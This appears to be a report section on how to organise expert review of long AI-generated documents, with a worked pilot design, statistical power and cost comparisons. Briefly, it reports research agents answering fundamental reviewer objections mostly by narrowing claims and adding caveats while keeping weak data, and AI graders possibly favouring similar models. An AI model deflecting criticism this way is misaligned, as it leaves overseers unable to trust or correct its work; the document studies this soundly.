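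*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) hypothesises that evaluators judge machine translation less favourably when they see whole documents, because some errors become apparent only in context. Similarly, in a long AI report, a figure on page 3 might contradict one on page 40 even though both paragraphs read well.

The GDPval results suggest that appearance also affects experts' preferences. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. Good formatting has value to a client, so the graders were not necessarily wrong. But someone who wants to know whether the work is correct should ask graders to judge accuracy separately.

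Not all long AI work is fluent. The reviewers of both AI research papers complained that the writing was hard to follow, even though the agents had already rewritten the papers to make them more accessible. Reviewers of such writing may spend their time working out what the agents did and have less left for checking whether it was right. The reviewers who are best at finding gaps in human specifications may also be best at finding errors in AI text, whether or not it is fluent, but this is conjecture.

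In an inspection, the author can explain an odd choice or correct a misunderstanding, and Land suggested that the author's presence might reduce false positives. The maintainers in METR's study had no author to question. METR points out that human programmers usually revise their code after feedback, while the AI systems had only one attempt, so some of the rejected changes might have been easy to fix.

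An AI can answer questions and revise its work, but that may not help much. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the research agents' work, the agents responded to fundamental objections mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they kept the same weak data and methods.

However, AI systems may leave better records than human authors do. The agents kept their code and logs, and one wrote a script to reproduce all its results, so a reviewer can check what the agent did without relying on its explanation. Reading such records might make up for the missing conversation, but that is conjecture, and it takes time that the reviewer might have spent on the paper itself.

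An AI project may combine, for example, statistics, medicine and software in a way that no available reviewer fully understands. One of the original authors who reviewed the AI research papers recognised that much of the AI's contribution already existed in two earlier works. A reviewer from a neighbouring field could easily have missed this. Adding a statistician at *Medicina Clínica* also helped, which is similar evidence that specialist knowledge is useful.

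The HealthBench data don't support matching graders to questions by speciality, but they are a weak test of it. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's speciality from the cases that physician graded, and many of the questions concerned general medicine, where a specialist would have less of an advantage than on an unusual research question.

One solution is to divide the review by field, much as perspective-based reading divides it by role. The statistician would check the analysis and the physician the medical claims. The gains at Bosch give some reason for optimism, but it is conjecture that they would carry over to AI work. Dividing the review by field could also leave nobody responsible for errors between fields, such as a correct calculation that answers the wrong medical question, so at least one person should read the whole argument.

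Expert review takes so much time that it already seriously limits how much AI work can be checked. For each AI model in GDPval, OpenAI collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks and had three people grade every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, those comparisons would take one expert about a working year. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two research papers, partly because a thorough review takes an expert days.

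To learn how good an AI system is on average, experts can read a sample of its work. Freitag and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, results were more accurate when evaluators judged three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they judged longer passages from fewer documents. They estimated that a reliable ranking needed 951 ratings per system for German but 3,720 for English, so a sample large enough for one kind of material may be much too small for another.

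Checking a sample of AI reports does not protect someone who will use all of them. If an expert reads 10 of 100 reports and finds a dangerous error in one, the other 90 probably contain more, but nobody knows where. Reading three sentences from a report is also unlikely to reveal a contradiction between its chapters. A company could have experts read the highest-stakes reports and check the rest more lightly, but someone would have to be able to tell which reports have the highest stakes.

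An AI can read far more than a person can, so it might find possible errors for experts to judge. The AI reviewers that the research agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, both noticed that the agent had hand-picked convenient examples. But the experts treated this as one of the most damaging faults, while the AI reviews listed it alongside many minor concerns, and the agents treated all these concerns as similarly important.

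Kirgis and colleagues could not establish how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well. One outside AI reviewing tool was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, so the choice of AI reviewer can also matter.

AI evaluators may also favour work like their own. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often about the work of capable OpenAI models. In the literary study by Zhang and colleagues, the best automatic evaluator preferred the human translation to the leading machine translations in fewer than 10 percent of cases, while professionals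 preferred it in 94 percent. That evaluator used GPT-4o mini, a small, now outdated model, so newer evaluators may do better.

A list of candidate errors also takes time to check. Suppose an AI critic reports 60 possible errors in a document, 12 of them are real, and an expert needs five minutes to judge each of the 60. Checking them all would take five hours, or 25 minutes per real error found. Someone who could discard half the list without losing a real error would save two and a half hours, but choosing that half requires much of the skill the list was meant to replace.

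None of these studies measured whether human reviewers find more errors with an AI's list of errors than without one. A good list might work like a checklist written for a single document, avoiding the problem of checklists that cover only an organisation's past defects. It might also discourage reviewers from looking for anything else. A sensible precaution is to have experts record their own findings before they see the AI's, much as inspection teams read separately before they meet, although the benefit with AI critics is conjecture.

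## Running a pilot and dividing the budget

An organisation with a lot of long AI work to check can run a pilot where its reviewers check documents with known errors using two procedures, one of them new. It can then estimate how much its reviewers differ, how much the new procedure helps them, and how much each extra error found would cost. For the invented company in this section, adding a second reviewer is the cheapest option when there are few documents to check. When there are more, the best option is choosing reviewers more carefully for a small team and writing better instructions for a larger one.

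### Preparing the documents

The pilot documents should resemble the work that reviewers will check later. The best source is past AI work in which people have since found errors, for example because a client complained or someone could not reproduce a figure. Two people who know the subject should confirm each error, because a few wrongly recorded errors can distort the results. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell correct hardware designs from faulty ones. Six of the 120 designs labelled faulty actually worked and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six made up half of the faults the models seemed to miss.

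Past work yields only the errors that somebody noticed, so the planner should add seeded ones, which are easy to make too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers and found his first attempts too basic. He made harder ones by deleting necessary information, such as how the main measure was calculated.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, provide a useful template for a pilot. They made three altered copies of each scientific paper, each with four errors of different types, and varied the errors from subtle to blatant. They also kept a copy with no added errors to count false positives. Four errors per copy is realistic, but a reviewer would have to read eight documents to encounter 30 errors. A pilot on long documents will probably need more errors in each, though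 this may make reviewers unusually alert.

### Assigning the reviewers

Suppose the company has six documents that each contain ten known defects and take three hours to read. The planner divides the documents into two packets of three and randomly assigns 24 reviewers to four groups of six.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packet A, current procedure | Packet B, new procedure |
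| 2 | Packet B, current procedure | Packet A, new procedure |
| 3 | Packet A, new procedure | Packet B, current procedure |
| 4 | Packet B, new procedure | Packet A, current procedure |

Twelve reviewers use each procedure on each packet, and twelve use it in each session. A harder packet, or tiredness in the second session, therefore affects both procedures equally. The planner should add one corrected document to each packet to count false positives. Whoever scores the reports should not know which procedure each reviewer used.

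Reviewers should practise the new procedure on other documents first, or the pilot will only measure how well beginners use it. *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, 2021) recommends training people more intensively and tracking their improvement before formally testing a technique.

The main weakness of this design is that groups 3 and 4 may keep using the new procedure when they should return to the current one. Medical researchers can wait for one drug to leave the body before testing another. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that this is often impossible with software techniques, which participants would have to unlearn. In their survey of 67 experiments with designs like this one, researchers included this carryover in their statistical models in only about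 3 percent of cases.

Carryover makes the new procedure look less useful than it is. If the true gain is 8 points and groups 3 and 4 keep half of it after switching back, the pilot will show an average gain of only 6. The planner can check for this by comparing the procedures in the first session, before anyone has switched, but that comparison has about twice the standard error, so it would reveal only severe carryover.

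Reviewers can't go back to being untrained, so to test a training course, the planner should train a randomly chosen half of them and compare that half with the rest, as the *BMJ* trial did.

### Fitting the model

The planner records whether each reviewer found each known defect, which gives 24 × 60, or 1,440, results. A logistic model then estimates the chance *p* that a reviewer finds a defect:

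log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = document + order + procedure + reviewer + reviewer by procedure

The logarithm keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100 percent. "Order" distinguishes the first session from the second, and the last term lets the new procedure help some reviewers more than others.

| Term | What it measures | What to do if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Document | How much harder some documents are than others | Adjust reviewers' scores for what they read, and give hard documents a second reviewer |
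| Order | How much reviewers improve or tire by the second session | Pay for more practice if they improve, or shorten the sessions if they tire |
| Procedure | The average gain from the new procedure | Adopt it if the gain is worth the cost |
| Reviewer | How much reviewers differ when they use the same procedure | Test candidates and choose the best |
| Reviewer by procedure | How much the gain varies between reviewers | Find out who benefits before requiring everyone to use it |

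The planner should not divide the budget according to how much variance each term explains, because a procedure can explain little variance and still help everyone.

Leaving out the last term can make the result look more certain than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that analysts can overestimate statistical power when they ignore that the same person judged many items. Gains can also be very unequal, as Zubeldia and colleagues found when they tested three AI reviewers on astrophysics papers. Replacing a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions raised the detection rate from 12 to 37 percent for one model and from 37 to 53 percent for another. The average gain across the three was 14 points, even though the best model stayed at about 61 percent.

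### How precise the pilot would be

Suppose reviewers find 50 percent of the defects on average. The standard error of one reviewer's score on 30 defects, from chance alone, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9.1 points. The difference between that reviewer's two scores has a standard error of 9.1 × √2, or about 12.9 points. Averaging the differences of 24 reviewers reduces this to:

12.9 ÷ √24 ≈ 2.6 percentage points

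A true gain of 8 points is about three times the standard error, so the pilot would find a statistically significant gain about 86 percent of the time. But if the pilot showed a gain of 8 points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13, so the planner should ask whether 3 points would justify the cost.

Evaluations of long AI-generated text are usually much smaller. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers that used human evaluators for such text. None of the papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and the median number of evaluators was three among those that reported it. With three reviewers, the standard error in this pilot would be 7.5 points, almost as large as the gain.

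The standard error of 2.6 points assumes that nothing carries over between sessions, that finding one defect does not affect the chance of finding another, and that everyone gains equally from the new procedure. If the true gains vary with a standard deviation of *s* points, the standard error becomes √((12.9² + *s*²) ÷ 24).

| Standard deviation of true gains | Standard error | Chance of detecting an average gain of 8 points |
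|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.6 points | 86% |
| 5 points | 2.8 points | 81% |
| 10 points | 3.3 points | 67% |
| 15 points | 4.0 points | 51% |

A standard deviation of 10 points would mean that about one reviewer in five did worse with the new procedure.

The planner should probably prepare for something like that. In 35 software experiments where people used one technique and then another, Kitchenham and colleagues estimated that the correlation between a person's two results was only 0.2 to 0.3. In this pilot, the correlation would be about 0.55 if everyone gained equally and reviewers' lasting abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points. With the same overall spread in scores, a correlation of 0.25 would raise the standard error to 3.4 points, and the company would need about 40 reviewers to bring it back to 2.6. But most of the 35 experiments were the researchers' own, and they suspect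 that limited training or toy tasks may have lowered the correlations. Trained people reading real work might be more consistent.

If the gains do vary, a lower score with the new procedure doesn't by itself justify returning a reviewer to the old one. If true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, only about 38 percent of the variance in measured gains reflects real differences (10² ÷ (10² + 12.9²)). A reviewer who scored 10 points lower with the new procedure was 18 points below the average gain of 8. The best estimate of the reviewer's true gain is 8 − 18 × 0.38, or about 1 point, so it would be better to test the reviewer again than to switch procedures.

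### What each extra defect costs

Without any changes, an average reviewer at the invented company finds 50 percent of the defects. Using a 20-defect test to choose the top quarter of candidates adds about 8.5 percentage points, and the new instructions add 8. Doing both would raise the rate to about 66.5 percent if the two gains are additive, or to somewhat less if strong reviewers benefit less from the instructions.

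A second average reviewer would raise the rate to 75 percent if the two missed defects independently, and to less than that if they tended to miss the same ones. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of finding any defect in the easy half and a 20 percent chance in the hard half. Each still finds 50 percent on average, but together they find only:

1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 2 = 66%

Litvak found that the best AI system caught 71 of his 100 planted errors and that all the systems together caught 93. The 11 systems he lists would almost certainly have caught all 100 if they had missed errors independently, so they probably tended to miss the same ones. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In the pilot, the planner can measure how much reviewers' misses overlap, without any more reading, by merging the lists of two reviewers who read the same packet with the same procedure.

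To compare costs, suppose every document has ten defects and the company spends the following hours:

- A second reviewer takes three hours per document, and merging the two lists takes half an hour.
- Building a hiring test takes 40 hours. Testing four candidates for each job takes another 28, with six hours of reading and one of scoring for each candidate.
- Writing instructions takes 100 hours, and teaching them takes six hours per reviewer.
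- Preparing a training course takes 60 hours, and attending it takes eight hours per reviewer. The course has a lasting benefit of 5 points, about the same as the *BMJ* workshop's advantage after six months.

With ten reviewers and 400 documents, for example, the instructions take 160 hours and help reviewers find 0.8 more defects per document, or 320 in total. That is half an hour per extra defect. The table gives the hours per extra defect for each option.

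| Option | Gain in points | Two reviewers, 40 documents | Two reviewers, 400 documents | Ten reviewers, 400 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers | 8.5 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| New instructions | 8 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Both | 16.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Training course | 5 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Second reviewer, independent misses | 25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second reviewer, shared misses | 16 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

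For the team of two, a second reviewer is cheapest up to about 80 documents if misses are independent, or about 50 if they are shared, and choosing reviewers is cheapest beyond that. For the team of ten, a second reviewer is cheapest up to about 140 documents if misses are independent, or about 90 if they are shared, and writing instructions is cheapest beyond that. Screening costs rise with every hire, so choosing reviewers costs less than writing instructions only for teams of up to three. For both teams, training would be cheaper than either of these if its lasting gain were more than about 7 points.

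Small changes in reading time can change the ranking. If the instructions add half an hour to every document, each extra defect they help find takes a further 0.6 hours, and choosing reviewers then takes less time per extra defect than using instructions for both teams. The comparison leaves out any higher pay that better reviewers might demand.

The option that takes the least time may not find enough defects. If finding a defect saves five hours of later work, every option in the table saves more time than it takes, and a company could combine several. But adding reviewers stops being worthwhile fairly soon. Even if reviewers miss defects independently, a third average reviewer raises the share of defects found by only 12.5 percentage points, at 2.8 hours per extra defect, and a fourth raises it by 6.25 points, at 5.6 hours per extra defect.

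In *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, Biffl and Halling (2003) used experimental data and a probabilistic model. They also found that as effort increased, the cost of the defects found by the last added reviewer rose more than proportionally. In their analysis, teams that combined different reading techniques were considerably more effective than teams that used only the best one. It may therefore be better to give the second reviewer different instructions than to add a third.

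A company could also divide the same hours among more people. In an experiment described in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), researchers concluded that several testers working under time pressure could together find 71 percent more defects for the same effort. But someone would have to remove duplicate findings, and reviewers who hurry through a long AI report may miss contradictions between distant sections.

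The pilot will take 576 hours if 24 reviewers each read eight documents, including the two corrected ones. At five hours per defect, an 8-point gain saves four hours per document, so the company would need to review 144 documents just to recover the reading time. If it has only 40 documents to check, it should skip the pilot and pay for a second reviewer. A company that is hiring can get more from a pilot by including candidates, since their scores can also serve as a hiring test.

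### Signs that the plan is failing

After the pilot, the company should track who finds which defects in ordinary work. On the compiler project, Porter and colleagues gave every valid issue a number, and reviewers who had found it while reading alone wrote that number in their notes. The researchers then used repair records and interviews to separate true defects from false positives.

The pilot may also mislead because its seeded errors were unlike real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 hardware designs, using 12 AI models. The models missed real faults 28 times in 504 attempts, but artificial ones only 9 times. The planner should calculate the gain separately for real and seeded errors. If the new procedure adds 14 points on seeded errors and 2 on real ones, the average of 8 is misleading, and the company should expect a gain closer to 2.

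Reviewers who flag everything can also look excellent if the company counts only the defects they find. One AI model in the hardware study missed fewer than 2 percent of the faulty designs but rejected 59 percent of the correct ones. People also differ in how often they raise false alarms. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), participants who used AI to help write software tests produced between 0 and 32 false positives each, and those who wrote more tests tended to produce more false positives. Scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) judged 6 percent of the criticisms by top-rated human reviewers to be incorrect, compared with 14 percent for the lowest-rated.

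The clearest sign is a long list of problems in a corrected document. As in a hiring test, the company should count the time spent rejecting false positives and credit a find only if the reviewer explains the actual defect. Another model in the hardware study flagged 74 percent of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41 percent.

A checklist may narrow reviewers' attention even if it raises their average score. Suppose half the defects in the pilot are of types on the checklist, and using it raises reviewers' detection rate from 50 to 75 percent for those types but lowers it from 50 to 41 percent for the others. The average rises by 8 percentage points. But if only a quarter of the defects in real work are of the listed types, reviewers will find 49.5 percent of all defects, slightly fewer than without the checklist. To detect this effect, the planner should include some defects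 in the pilot that the checklist's author has not seen and score them separately.

A company that relies on a few of its best reviewers can run short of reviewing time. Two reviewers who can each read ten documents a week can't handle 30. Either documents will wait longer, the reviewers will read faster and miss more, or the company will have to find other people. At Lucent, six developers from outside the regular pool of 11 had to help inspect the compiler code, mostly at peak periods.

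Reviewers' skill may not carry over to a new subject. If it doesn't, their scores on documents from the old and new subjects will be only weakly correlated. If the correlation were 0.25, in the range that Kitchenham and colleagues found between techniques, choosing the top quarter of reviewers would gain about 4.8 points instead of 8.5, and each extra defect would cost almost twice as much to find. A company that moves from checking AI-written software to checking AI-written medical reports should therefore retest its reviewers on medical reports before relying on their old scores.
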